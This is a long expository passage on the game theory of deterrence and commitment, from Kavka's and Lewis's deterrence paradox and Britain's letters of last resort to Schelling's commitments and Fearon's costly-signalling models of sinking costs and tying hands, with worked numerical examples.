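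Lewis then argued that none of this applies to actual nuclear deterrence. A president whose country had just suffered a large attack would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would not know how many of his people would survive, how many missiles the enemy had left, or whether the enemy meant to fire them. A counterattack might achieve nothing but vengeance, or it might disarm the enemy or stop the war, and he could not know which. His intention could therefore be to retaliate only if retaliating was right, given what he knew. Lewis thought this modest intention provided "deterrence galore", because even a strike confined to the enemy's remaining weapons would be a catastrophe for the enemy.

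Lewis argues convincingly that the president would not know whether a strike would help. But that is hardly a reason to launch one, and Lewis granted that surrender might turn out to be best. Kavka and Kenny suggested to him that the paradox would return at the highest level of escalation, where the threat to answer an all-out attack on cities with another keeps a smaller nuclear war from growing. Lewis replied that nobody could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening. McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) raises a difficulty for that reply by observing that in virtually every realistic case, limited nuclear threats frighten people because the war might escalate. If so, Lewis's modest intention deters partly because people fear a massacre that he hoped nobody intended.

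### Plans and resolute choice

Later writers asked whether people have good reason to stick to their plans. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) contrasts two ways of planning. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and discards any plan he would abandon, as in backward induction. A resolute chooser carries out a plan because he adopted it, even if he would choose differently starting afresh. A resolute defender could therefore make a sincere threat.

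In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's in two weeks, and both do better if they harvest together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. His neighbour sees this and doesn't help him. Gauthier argues that the first farmer should compare whole courses of action. On this view, he can't choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it, so his best course is to give his word and keep it.

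The farmer who keeps his word still ends up better off than if he had never given it, but a defender who carries out a failed threat does not. He gets −105, and if the attack was coming anyway, he would have got −100 by never making the threat. This difference helps explain why Gauthier stopped extending his theory to threats. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* compares Gauthier's 1984 theory, which made it rational to carry out both assurances and threats, with his 1994 theory, which covers only assurances.

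Michael Bratman emphasised in 1987 that people need stable plans because they can't rethink everything at every moment. But in 1998 he denied that this stability extends to drinking the toxin. Someone who breaks a diet will usually regret it later, whereas someone who has the million and doesn't drink the toxin will not. A defender who holds his fire after a nuclear attack probably won't regret doing so either.

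### Dispositions, intentions and devices

Much of this argument conflates dispositions, intentions and devices. As MacIntosh complains, Gauthier used "intention", "disposition", "policy" and "plan" almost interchangeably.

| | What it is | Can the defender still hold his fire after an attack? | What the challenger has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A settled tendency, such as vengefulness | Yes, but he may not want to | That the defender is that sort of person |
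| Intention | A decision about what to do | Yes | That he has decided, and will not change his mind |
| Device | An arrangement that retaliates for him or penalises him for not doing so | No, or only at a price | That the arrangement exists and works |

A leader may be vengeful without having chosen to be and without any argument for it. An intention is easier to drop than vengefulness, and Kavka's puzzle is about how hard it is to form one without a reason to carry it out. A device that forced the person to act would remove the puzzle, so the billionaire's contract rules such devices out. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the defender would carry out his threat. Such a commitment would make the threat credible without anyone having to show that retaliating is rational.

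Dworkin compared an ordinary intention to retaliate with a machine that fires automatically. The machine makes an attack less likely because the threat is more believable, but it makes retaliation more likely if an attack comes, because nobody can change their mind. A secret decision not to retaliate removes the risk of a deliberate massacre, but it requires lying and could be exposed.

### The letters of last resort

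Britain's arrangement for nuclear retaliation falls between a leader's intention and an automatic device. At least one of its four nuclear-armed submarines is always on patrol. Each new prime minister writes to the four commanders by hand, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed everyone who could give the order. The letters stay in safes on board, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, or putting the submarine under an ally's command.

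The enemy never reads a prime minister's letter, so an order to retaliate deters no better than an order to hold fire. In Kavka's terms, the hidden order has no autonomous effects, and his first condition fails because a bluff would work just as well. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless therefore loses no deterrence by secretly forbidding it. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, was among those who might have had to decide if Harold Wilson had been killed. He said decades later that he would not have retaliated, which the Soviet Union had no way of knowing at the time.

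The existence of the letters can still deter. Without some such arrangement, a challenger might hope to escape retaliation by killing the British leadership in the first few minutes, but with the letters in place he has to guess what the prime minister wrote. With the earlier payoffs, a chance of retaliation above about 9 per cent deters him. If he thinks that one prime minister in ten would order retaliation and that the commander would certainly obey, the chance is 10 per cent and he does not attack, but if he thinks that only four commanders in five would obey, it falls to 8 per cent and he attacks.

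Secrecy also fails if the prime minister's views are well known. Jeremy Corbyn said in 2015, as leader of the opposition, that he would not use nuclear weapons if he became prime minister. If he had taken office, a challenger could have guessed fairly well what his letters said. A resolute prime minister can't use the letters to prove her resolve, because nobody can read them. The letters also don't help against a smaller attack that the government survives, since the prime minister would then have to decide for herself how to respond.

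Writing the order is much easier than intending to drink the toxin, because it is an ordinary act. But a commander then faces the hard choice of whether to obey it. Lewis thought that crews would be right to obey an order to fire because it would come from someone who was probably better informed than they were. Whoever wrote a letter of last resort, however, may have done so years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why.

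## Commitment: changing what it costs to back down

A defender who gets −100 by holding his fire and −105 by retaliating can make retaliation the better choice by lowering his own payoff from restraint below −105. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) built a theory of bargaining on moves like this, in which a player gains by making some of his own later options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the first major book on game theory.

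His simplest example is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he won't go above $16,000, the seller can expect him to give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off than not buying, but now it would leave him $4,000 worse off, so he will refuse to pay more than $16,000. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

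### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling used "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A warning is a statement that one will do something one would have reason to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is probably making a threat. In the family car, the strict father and the lenient father use the same words, but only the lenient father is making a threat, because he would prefer not to carry it out. Most writers on deterrence call both threats, and Schelling himself later wrote that some threats are "inherently persuasive".

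To make a promise is to say you will do something the other side wants, though you may later be tempted not to. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat is costly to its maker if it fails, while a promise is costly if it succeeds. Promises can be as hard to believe as threats. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will talk. The victim's best hope might be to confess to a crime of his own that the kidnapper could expose, so that the kidnapper can believe his promise to stay silent.

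A commitment is a step that makes a threat or promise believable by removing the option of backing down or making it less attractive. It can be unconditional, like the buyer's bet, or it can apply only if the other side does something, as deterrence requires.

### The cost *k*

Suppose the defender arranges to suffer an extra cost, *k*, if the challenger attacks and he does not retaliate.

| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff without *k* | Defender's payoff with *k* |
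|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 10 | −100 | −100 − *k* |
| Attack, retaliation | −100 | −105 | −105 |

If *k* is 10, holding fire gives the defender −110, so he prefers to retaliate. The challenger foresees this and doesn't attack. Any *k* above 5 has the same effect, and the peaceful equilibrium is now subgame perfect. It also meets Zagare and Kilgour's requirement that a defender prefer to carry out his threat. The defender avoids *k* even if the threat fails, because he then retaliates.

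In his lecture on burning one's boats, Bonatti (2015) separates the direct effect of such a move from its strategic effect. The direct effect of *k* can only hurt the defender, since it lowers one of his payoffs and raises none. The strategic effect is that the challenger stays at home, which raises the defender's payoff from −100 to 0.

A penalty that is too small leaves the defender worse off than no penalty. If *k* is 4, the defender still holds his fire, the challenger still attacks, and the defender ends up with −104 instead of −100. When the victim is an ally, holding fire gives −20 − *k* and retaliating gives −120, so *k* has to be more than 100. A penalty of 50 would be enough to make the defender retaliate for an attack on the homeland, but not for an attack on the ally. The challenger doesn't have to know *k* exactly. With these payoffs, he won't attack if he thinks the chance that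 *k* is large enough is more than one in eleven.

The source of *k* is less clear. The usual candidates are disgrace, loss of office and the contempt of allies, but these penalties require survivors to impose them. A leader whose country has been destroyed may not care about disgrace, so even a penalty of 5 points could be hard to impose. If only the ally has suffered, many people remain who could punish the leader, but the punishment would have to be as bad for him as losing his own cities. Penalties of this sort seem better suited to smaller threats. If sending troops to help an ally would leave a leader only 10 points worse off than abandoning it, a *k* of 11 is enough, and an angry electorate might well impose that.

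### Burned bridges and steering wheels

Another method is to remove the option of backing down, which effectively makes *k* infinite. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, so its enemy can no longer count on it to retreat. Schelling found the principle in Xenophon, the Greek commander, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack. When Xenophon had to attack a hill himself, he left the defenders a way to escape.

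The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, shows both the appeal and the danger of commitment. Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving on while the other swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −5 for a crash. Slantchev uses these numbers for two states deciding whether to escalate a crisis. If nothing settles who should give way, each driver might drive on one time in five, in which case they crash one time in twenty-five. Each driver then averages −0.2 whether he drives on or swerves, so neither can do better by changing his odds.

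Now one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window, a trick usually credited to the strategist Herman Kahn. The other driver sees this and swerves, because swerving gets him −1 and crashing gets him −5. They avoid a crash, and the driver with no wheel gets 1 instead of an average of −0.2.

Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, uses the same example of throwing away the steering wheel to explain why a commitment has to be observable and irreversible. If the other driver doesn't see it happen, he will still drive on one time in five, and the risk of a crash rises from 4 per cent to 20 per cent. The driver who threw away his wheel gains nothing, since his average payoff is still −0.2, and the other driver's average falls to −1.8.

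A driver who expects the other to keep his wheel should throw away his own, but if both do so, they are certain to crash. Suppose they decide at the same moment and each then sees what the other has done. With these payoffs, in the equilibrium that treats both drivers alike, each throws away his wheel 3 times in 13. Being able to throw away the wheels raises the overall risk of a crash from 1 in 25 to 1 in 13 and lowers each driver's average payoff from −0.2 to about −0.38, so both would be better off if neither could do it.

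Slantchev sees a similar danger in the crisis of July 1914. Russia needed to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but because of its railway timetables it could not turn a partial mobilisation into a full one. A partial mobilisation would have left it open to a German attack, so it mobilised fully. Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with a rapid attack on France and required invading Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise. The timetables left very little time to negotiate, though historians still argue about how far they caused the war.

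### Seen in time and hard to undo

The timing of a commitment matters as much as the commitment itself. Schelling discussed a newspaper report about striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks. The engine driver is in a weak position while he stays in his cab, because he can stop the train faster than they can get out of the way. He should therefore set the train to a slow speed, jump off, and climb back on when it has passed through the station. The strikers can defeat this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but they have to tell him before he jumps.

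The other side also has to see and understand the commitment. In 1950 the Chinese tried to warn the Americans that they would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea. The Americans kept advancing, and Schelling could not say whether they had missed the message, misunderstood it or disbelieved it. China then moved its army into Korea secretly, which allowed a surprise attack but meant the troops could not deter the advance. Schelling thought an early, conspicuous entry might have persuaded the American-led forces to stop where they were.

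A subtler problem is that the other side may help to reverse the commitment. The house seller could offer the person who took the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it. Once a threat has failed, the challenger and the defender both want to avoid the punishment. Schelling advised negotiators to help an opponent interpret his commitment in a way that would let him give way without breaking it. A challenger could therefore attack and then shrink *k* by giving the defender an excuse to back down.

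### The price of being bound

If a commitment fails to deter an attack, the defender must fight a war he would rather have avoided. He loses only 5 points this way in the homeland game but 100 in the ally game. Gauthier's calculation for intentions also applies to commitments, so committing to defend the ally is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of attack by more than five-sixths.

One government can sometimes make a commitment that another has to honor. After losing the Chinese civil war, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, and Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland coast. Chiang moved many of his best troops to Quemoy. They could not easily have left under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Schelling thought this was shrewd. Washington had never deliberately chosen to defend the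 island, and Schelling supposed that almost everyone in America, including the president, would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. But by 1958 Washington felt unable to abandon it under pressure.

### Commitments and signals

A commitment changes what the defender will do, whereas a signal reveals what he would have done anyway. In the retaliation game, only one of the ten leaders was vengeful enough to retaliate. If all ten accept a penalty of 10 for holding fire, all ten will retaliate. The challenger's estimate of the chance of retaliation rises from one in ten to certainty, although he still cannot tell which leader is vengeful.

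Now suppose there is no penalty, but the vengeful leader does something the other nine would not find worth copying. All ten would respond to an attack just as before, but the challenger can now identify the one who would retaliate. The signal protects that leader but exposes the other nine to attack, because they had been safe only while the challenger couldn't tell them from the vengeful one.

Schelling was mostly interested in commitments. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa. He read the resolution as a ceremony that created an obligation. He wrote that the United States gives up options "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions".

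The same act can both reveal what kind of leader is making a threat and commit him to carrying it out. For example, a public pledge might lower a leader's payoff from holding fire by 50. The vengeful leader loses nothing by making it, since he was going to retaliate anyway. An ordinary leader who makes it will now retaliate as well. But a leader who would get −300 from killing millions of people would still hold his fire and lose the 50, so he has a reason not to make the pledge unless he is confident that it will deter the challenger. A challenger who hears the pledge learns that he is probably not facing such a leader, and that an ordinary leader is now bound to retaliate. Fearon later called this kind of signal "tying hands".

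### Loopholes and salami tactics

Many leaders would like to deter an attack without committing themselves to war, so they leave themselves a way out. President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles announced that they might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like the start of an attack on Formosa. Such vagueness makes a commitment less risky for the leader who makes it, but also weaker. If it is unclear whether the challenger has crossed the line, both sides will favour the interpretation that lets them avoid a fight.

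Schelling thought this had happened in Berlin in 1961. The Western powers were firmly committed to the western half of the city but only loosely to the city as a whole. When the Wall went up, they could decide they had no duty to knock it down, and he suspected the Soviets had expected that decision.

A challenger can also keep each step too small to trigger a response, which strategists call salami tactics. Schelling, who credited children with inventing them, described a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Slantchev imagines the Soviets taking West Berlin in the same way, without it ever being obvious that an invasion has begun. They send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to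 calm the border after incidents they staged themselves, and finally they close the road into the city.

Suppose the ally's territory comes in ten slices, each worth 2 to the defender and 1 to the challenger. If the defender retaliates with nuclear weapons, he loses cities worth 100 to him, whether he does it over one slice or all ten, so *k* has to be more than 100 even for one slice. Few voters would punish a leader that severely for ignoring the loss of a village. But the challenger also gains only 1 from a slice. If he would lose 100 in a retaliation, a chance of retaliation above 1/101, or about 1 per cent, should deter him. Salami tactics help the challenger only if they shrink the chance of a response more than they shrink the prize. They probably do when the slices are thin and the only possible response is nuclear. But a challenger can still misjudge how much the defender will put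 up with, as Schelling thought the Soviets had misjudged the United States in Cuba.

One defence is to be unreasonable now and then. Schelling compared this to laying an occasional booby trap at random when one cannot afford a reliable tripwire everywhere. Another is to divide the threat into small parts as well. Schelling suggested that a donor who wants to stop a government misusing aid should cut the aid slightly for each small misuse, because ending it altogether would hurt both sides too much for the threat to be believable. The donor can prove that he means it by making the first few cuts, which do him little harm. A defender who can only threaten to burn cities cannot prove it this way, because he has no small punishments to carry out.

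## How a costly signal tells the resolved from the bluffer

A resolved defender needs a signal that an unresolved one would not find worth copying. Sending it might leave him worse off immediately, or only if the challenger attacks and he backs down. In 1997 Fearon compared these two kinds of signal in a pair of small games, and most later work on signalling between states starts from those games.

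### Indices and diplomas

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked how one government can draw reliable conclusions from what another says and does. He divided the evidence into signals and indices. A signal, such as an ambassador's warning, is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. An index is evidence that a government either can't manipulate or would lose too much by manipulating, so an observer has more reason to trust it. Slantchev (2011), in *Military Threats*, translates Jervis's signals as cheap talk and his indices as costly signals, though he thinks Jervis's interest in psychology blurs the difference.

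The economist Michael Spence distinguished signals from indices differently in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), and his usage stuck. For Spence, an index is something a person can't change, such as sex, and a signal is something a person can change at a cost, such as education. In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell which applicants are which. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

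Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker spends 0.75 on schooling to raise his wage by 1, so he gets the schooling. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so he doesn't. The employers' rule correctly identifies the productive workers, even though Spence assumed that schooling made nobody more productive.

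In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently and so reveal themselves. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, and the observer learns nothing. In a semi-separating equilibrium, one type always sends the signal and the other sends it only some of the time, so the signal is evidence of the sender's type but not proof.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) traces Fearon's two signals to a distinction Spence made in 1976. Some signals cost a seller the same whatever the buyer does. Others are contracts whose cost depends on what the buyer later discovers about the goods. A money-back guarantee, for example, costs an honest seller very little and a crook a great deal.

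### Fearon's two games

In the games of Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. Each knows privately how much it is worth to him, and knows only how likely the other's various possible values are. An appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out the moves:

1. The defender chooses a signal, whose size can be zero or anything above it.
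2. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
3. If the challenger attacks, the defender either fights or gives up the prize.

Both sides know what a war would cost them and how likely the defender is to win it.

The two games differ only in when the defender bears the cost of his signal. If he sinks costs, he bears them at once and can't recover them. If he ties his hands, he suffers a penalty only if the challenger attacks and he gives in. That penalty works like *k*, the cost of holding fire in the retaliation game, except that the defender now chooses its size and the challenger doesn't know whether he would have fought without it.

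These two kinds of cost are ideal types. Fearon thought there were few pure examples of sinking costs, and *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (Altman and Quek 2024) found almost no clear-cut cases among the examples other scholars had given. Most of what states do to show resolve, such as mobilising troops, also makes them stronger. The pure cases are still worth working through because the two kinds of cost reveal resolve in different ways.

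Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, reduce Fearon's defender to two types. They mainly study signalling rules that a state fixes before it knows its own resolve, but they also solve the ordinary game, using numbers that keep the arithmetic short. The prize is worth 0.8 to the unresolved defender and 3 to the resolved one. The defender would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost him 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. In the table, *v* is the prize's value to the defender, *w* is its value to the challenger, and *s* is the size of the signal.

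| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff if he sinks costs | Defender's payoff if he ties his hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | *v* − *s* | *v* |
| Attack, defender gives in | *w* | −*s* | −*s* |
| Attack, war | 0.4*w* − 0.4 | 0.6*v* − 1.5 − *s* | 0.6*v* − 1.5 |

Without a signal, war gives the unresolved defender 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02, so he would rather give in and get 0. It gives the resolved defender 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3, so he fights.

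A challenger who is certain of a fight gets 0.4*w* − 0.4 by attacking, which is more than 0 only if he values the prize at more than 1. In the first example, challengers' values range evenly from 0 to 2.5, so the certainty of a fight deters 40 per cent of them and the rest attack. If the defender is certain to give in, they all attack.

Suppose that half of all defenders are resolved and that none of them can signal. A challenger who attacks gets the prize without a fight half the time, so his average payoff is 0.5*w* + 0.5(0.4*w* − 0.4) = 0.7*w* − 0.2. Anyone who values the prize at more than about 0.29 attacks, and only 11 per cent of challengers stay at home. The average payoff is 0.61 for a resolved defender and 0.09 for an unresolved one, or 0.35 overall. War breaks out 44 per cent of the time, always against a resolved defender. Many of those wars are mistakes, since a challenger who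 values the prize at between 0.29 and 1 would have stayed at home if he had known the defender was resolved.

### Paying in advance

Suppose that a defender can convince every challenger that he is resolved by spending a certain amount. An unresolved defender, who values the prize at 0.8, will keep it 40 per cent of the time if he spends that amount, so he will spend no more than 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A resolved defender gets 3 if he deters an attack and 0.3 if he has to fight, so a 40 per cent chance of deterring one is worth 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 to him. Any amount between 0.32 and 1.08 can therefore separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones.

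This differs slightly from Spence's model, in which productive workers can earn a diploma more easily than others can. Here the signal is equally costly for both defenders, but only the resolved one finds it worth sending, because it has more to gain from keeping the challenger away.

The cheapest signal that works costs 0.32, at which point the unresolved defender is indifferent and we can assume that he stays silent. The resolved defender then gets

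0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.32 = 1.06.

The unresolved defender gets a payoff of 0, because he doesn't send the signal, so every challenger can tell he is unresolved and attacks. If the two types of defender are equally likely, the average payoff is 0.53. The chance of war falls from 44 to 30 per cent, because war now happens only when a resolved defender faces a challenger whom nothing could deter.

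Defenders would behave differently if challengers held different beliefs. If challengers demanded a signal of 0.8 before they believed anybody, a resolved defender would send it, and if they ignored all signals, nobody would send one. Game theorists rule out such outcomes by asking who could gain from an unexpected signal. Suppose nobody signals, and then one defender sends a signal of 0.25. An unresolved defender was averaging 0.09 and would get only 0.32 − 0.25 = 0.07 even if the signal convinced everyone, so he would not have sent it. A resolved defender whose signal was believed would go from 0.61 to 1.13. The challenger should therefore conclude that the sender is resolved, which rules out the outcome where nobody signals. But once resolved defenders are signalling, silence is worth 0 to an unresolved one instead of 0.09, so he becomes willing to send a signal of up to 0.32, and resolved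 defenders must match that level to be believed. Similar reasoning rules out a required signal of 0.8, because a signal of 0.4 would already have shown that the defender was resolved.

In Fearon's game the defender can choose a signal of any size, but in equilibrium he either uses one particular size or sends no signal, a pattern Fearon called "all or nothing". Slantchev explains that the challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight for the prize, not exactly how much he values it. A smaller signal would leave the challenger in doubt about that, and a larger one would be wasteful because the doubt is already settled.

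Sinking costs cannot make an unresolved defender resolved. He has lost the money whether he fights or gives in, so the loss does not affect which he prefers. If no type of defender would ever fight, there is no resolve to reveal, and the challenger can ignore even a very expensive signal.

### Paying only for backing down

The resolved defender can tie his hands for free, however large the penalty, since he was going to fight anyway. An unresolved defender who copies him will keep the prize 40 per cent of the time, and the other 60 per cent of the time he will have to back down and pay. If the penalty is *s*, bluffing gives him

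0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6*s*,

which is less than 0 if *s* is more than about 0.53. The penalty has to be larger than the 0.32 that worked as a sunk cost because a bluffer pays it only six times out of ten.

With a penalty of 0.53 or a little more, the resolved defender signals and gets 1.2 + 0.18 = 1.38. The unresolved defender stays silent and gets 0, so the average is 0.69. The chance of war is 30 per cent, the same as with sunk costs, and challengers learn just as much. But no one incurs the penalty, because it would fall only on an unresolved defender who bluffed, and he stays silent.

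An unresolved defender could also accept a penalty so large that he would rather fight than incur it. War gives him −1.02, so any penalty above 1.02 is enough. In this example, he would do better to give the prize away, because six challengers in ten would attack him regardless and he would get 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.02 = −0.29 on average.

The unresolved defender's decision changes if challengers are easier to deter. The certainty of a fight still deters everyone who values the prize at less than 1, but if values range only from 0 to 1.5, that is two-thirds of challengers. Binding himself now gets him 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02 = 0.19 on average, which is better than 0, so he accepts the penalty and fights when someone attacks. The signal no longer sets the resolved defender apart, but he doesn't need it to, because either defender is now certain to fight.

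Tying his hands gives the defender a higher average payoff than sinking costs, but it also makes war more likely. If he could only sink costs, his payoff would average 0.78 and the chance of war would be one in six, because only the resolved half of defenders would fight the third of challengers who can't be deterred. When he ties his hands, his payoff averages 1.15, but both types of defender fight those challengers, so the chance of war doubles to one in three. An unresolved defender who would otherwise have given up something worth 0.8 to him instead fights a war that leaves him at −1.02.

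### Fearon's two results

Fearon proved that in equilibrium no leader bluffs by sinking costs or tying his hands and then giving in when challenged. He also proved that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war.

In the example where challengers' values ran up to 2.5, tying hands did not raise the risk of war because there were only two types of defender. In Fearon's own game, the defender's value can lie anywhere in a range, and usually some defenders in the middle would not fight by choice but would be willing to bind themselves.

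Suppose that defenders' values range evenly from 0 to 4, and keep the other figures from that example. Without a penalty for backing down, a defender fights only if the prize is worth at least 2.5 to him, because 0.6 × 2.5 equals the 1.5 that war costs. If defenders can only sink costs, those above 2.5 each spend 1 and the rest stay silent. If they can tie their hands, everyone above about 1.18 does so, with a penalty of at least 0.79, which is enough to make all of them fight. Compared with sinking costs, tying hands raises the share of defenders who stand firm from 38 to 70 per cent, defenders' average payoff from 0.21 to 0.75, and the chance of war from 23 to 42 per cent.

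Most of the extra wars involve defenders who value the prize at between 1.18 and 2.5. By the time the challenger attacks, these defenders prefer to fight, so they are not bluffing. But they would have given in if they had never made the threat.

### The puzzle of real bluffs

Leaders do bluff, and it sometimes works. Slantchev cites the Rhineland in 1936, when German troops marched in and France did nothing because it thought Hitler would probably fight if it resisted. Hitler had no intention of fighting. In 1939 Britain and France did intend to fight, but they still ended up at war. Fearon acknowledged that cases like the Rhineland were a puzzle for his model, because the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model doesn't seem to rule out all of them in practice.

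Perhaps people don't draw the inferences that the model requires. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sinking costs. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not give way as often as these players expected. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reports more encouraging results from a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the politicians thought a country was. These findings are compatible, because someone can raise his estimate of an opponent's resolve without raising it enough to back down.

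In Quek's 2020 experiments, American adults read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. Each read that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. For both sunk costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. This fits Fearon's "all or nothing" argument fairly well, since ordinary people seem to recognize that a bluffer could also send a low-cost signal.

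The experiments suggest that people reason roughly as the model's players do, but less sharply, which leaves some room for bluffs. Fearon's result also assumes that a leader who ties his hands can make the penalty for backing down as large as he likes, even large enough to make peace worse for him than war. Slantchev calls this assumption "heroic" when the penalty is something as vague as lost national honour and the alternative is the destruction of war. There is little evidence that leaders can create such large penalties.

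### When the penalty is too small

Sawada and colleagues work out what happens when the penalty is limited. In the earlier example, challengers' values run up to 2.5 and half of the defenders are resolved. The penalty had to be about 0.53 to keep the bluffers silent. Suppose no leader can make it larger than 0.2.

The resolved defender accepts the full 0.2, since he will never have to pay it. If every unresolved defender stayed silent, challengers would trust the signal, and bluffing would pay 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2. So some of them bluff. If they all did, challengers would attack so often that bluffing would lose money. In equilibrium the number of bluffers is such that an unresolved defender does equally well by bluffing or by staying silent. Three steps give the number:

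- If a bluff works with probability *x*, it pays 0.8*x* − 0.2(1 − *x*), which is 0 when *x* is 0.2. The signal must therefore deter one challenger in five, which means those who value the prize at less than 0.5.
- A challenger who values it at exactly 0.5 must be indifferent about attacking. He gains 0.5 from a bluffer and loses 0.2 by fighting a resolved defender, so five in seven of the defenders who signal must be resolved.
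- Out of a hundred defenders, fifty are resolved and signal. For them to make up five-sevenths of the total, twenty of the fifty unresolved defenders must signal too.

In this semi-separating case, 40 per cent of unresolved defenders bluff, and challengers call four bluffs in five. It looks more like real crises than Fearon's equilibrium does, because leaders sometimes make threats they don't mean and have trouble convincing anyone when they do mean them. The resolved defender deters only 20 per cent of challengers when he could have deterred 40 per cent, and he fights many of the others.

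With a limit of 0.1, the penalty is too small to discourage any defender from signaling, so challengers learn nothing from the signal. The table compares the outcomes.

| Signal available | Who uses it | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.35 | 44% |
| Back-down cost of up to 0.1 | Everyone (pooling) | 0.31 | 44% |
| Back-down cost of up to 0.2 | The resolved and 40% of the unresolved (semi-separating) | 0.42 | 40% |
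| Back-down cost of 0.53 or more | Only the resolved (separating) | 0.69 | 30% |
| Sunk cost of 0.32 | Only the resolved (separating) | 0.53 | 30% |

The defender does worse with a penalty of 0.1 than with no signal at all. Every defender has to make the threat, because one who kept quiet would look unresolved and every challenger would attack him. Since they all make it, the threat deters no more challengers than silence did when there was no signal, and unresolved defenders incur the penalty whenever a challenger calls their bluff. Sawada and colleagues conclude that the ability to create larger back-down costs can hurt a defender as well as help him.

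Small penalties also weaken Fearon's case for tying hands. When the penalty is limited to 0.2, the defender's average payoff is 0.42, compared with 0.53 from sinking costs, and he fights more wars. Sinking costs is the better method here unless more than about 85 per cent of defenders are resolved. When nearly all are resolved, few bluffers incur the penalty, challengers are wary anyway, and sinking costs wastes 0.32 for each resolved defender to prove what challengers already think likely.

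A limit on penalties can bring bluffing back. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, finds that leaders may also bluff when a signal sinks costs and ties hands at the same time, as mobilising an army does.

### When the resolved would pay less

A different objection is that resolved states may not care enough about avoiding war to send a costly signal. Reich, in *Dynamic Screening*, models a crisis in which each state can at any moment start a war, concede or keep waiting. Waiting is slightly costly, and conceding becomes more embarrassing as time passes. The least resolved states concede early because they fear an attack. The most resolved soon decide that waiting isn't worthwhile and go to war. The moderately resolved wait longest, so a long and costly effort at diplomacy is a sign of hesitation.

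Whether this undermines sunk-cost signals depends on why the resolved state is resolved. In the worked example, the resolved defender values the prize more, so he also gains more by keeping it in peace. But suppose two defenders both value the prize at 2, and war would cost the first 0.1 and the second 2. Fighting gives the first 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so he is resolved. It gives the second 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so he would give in and get 0. Deterring an attack is therefore worth only 0.9 to the resolved defender and 2 to the unresolved one, who would be willing to spend as much on a signal as the resolved defender would. Tying hands avoids this problem because the resolved defender never incurs the penalty for backing down, while a large enough penalty will either keep the unresolved defender silent or make him fight.

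The homeland version of the retaliation game has the same problem. An ordinary leader holds his fire after an attack and gets −100. A vengeful leader, for whom revenge is worth 10, retaliates and gets −95. Preventing the attack is therefore worth 100 to the ordinary leader but only 95 to the vengeful one, so no sunk cost can tell them apart. If the second leader were instead motivated by shame, he would get −110 for holding fire and −105 for retaliating, but his signal would still have to cost more than 100, about as much as he would lose in the attack.

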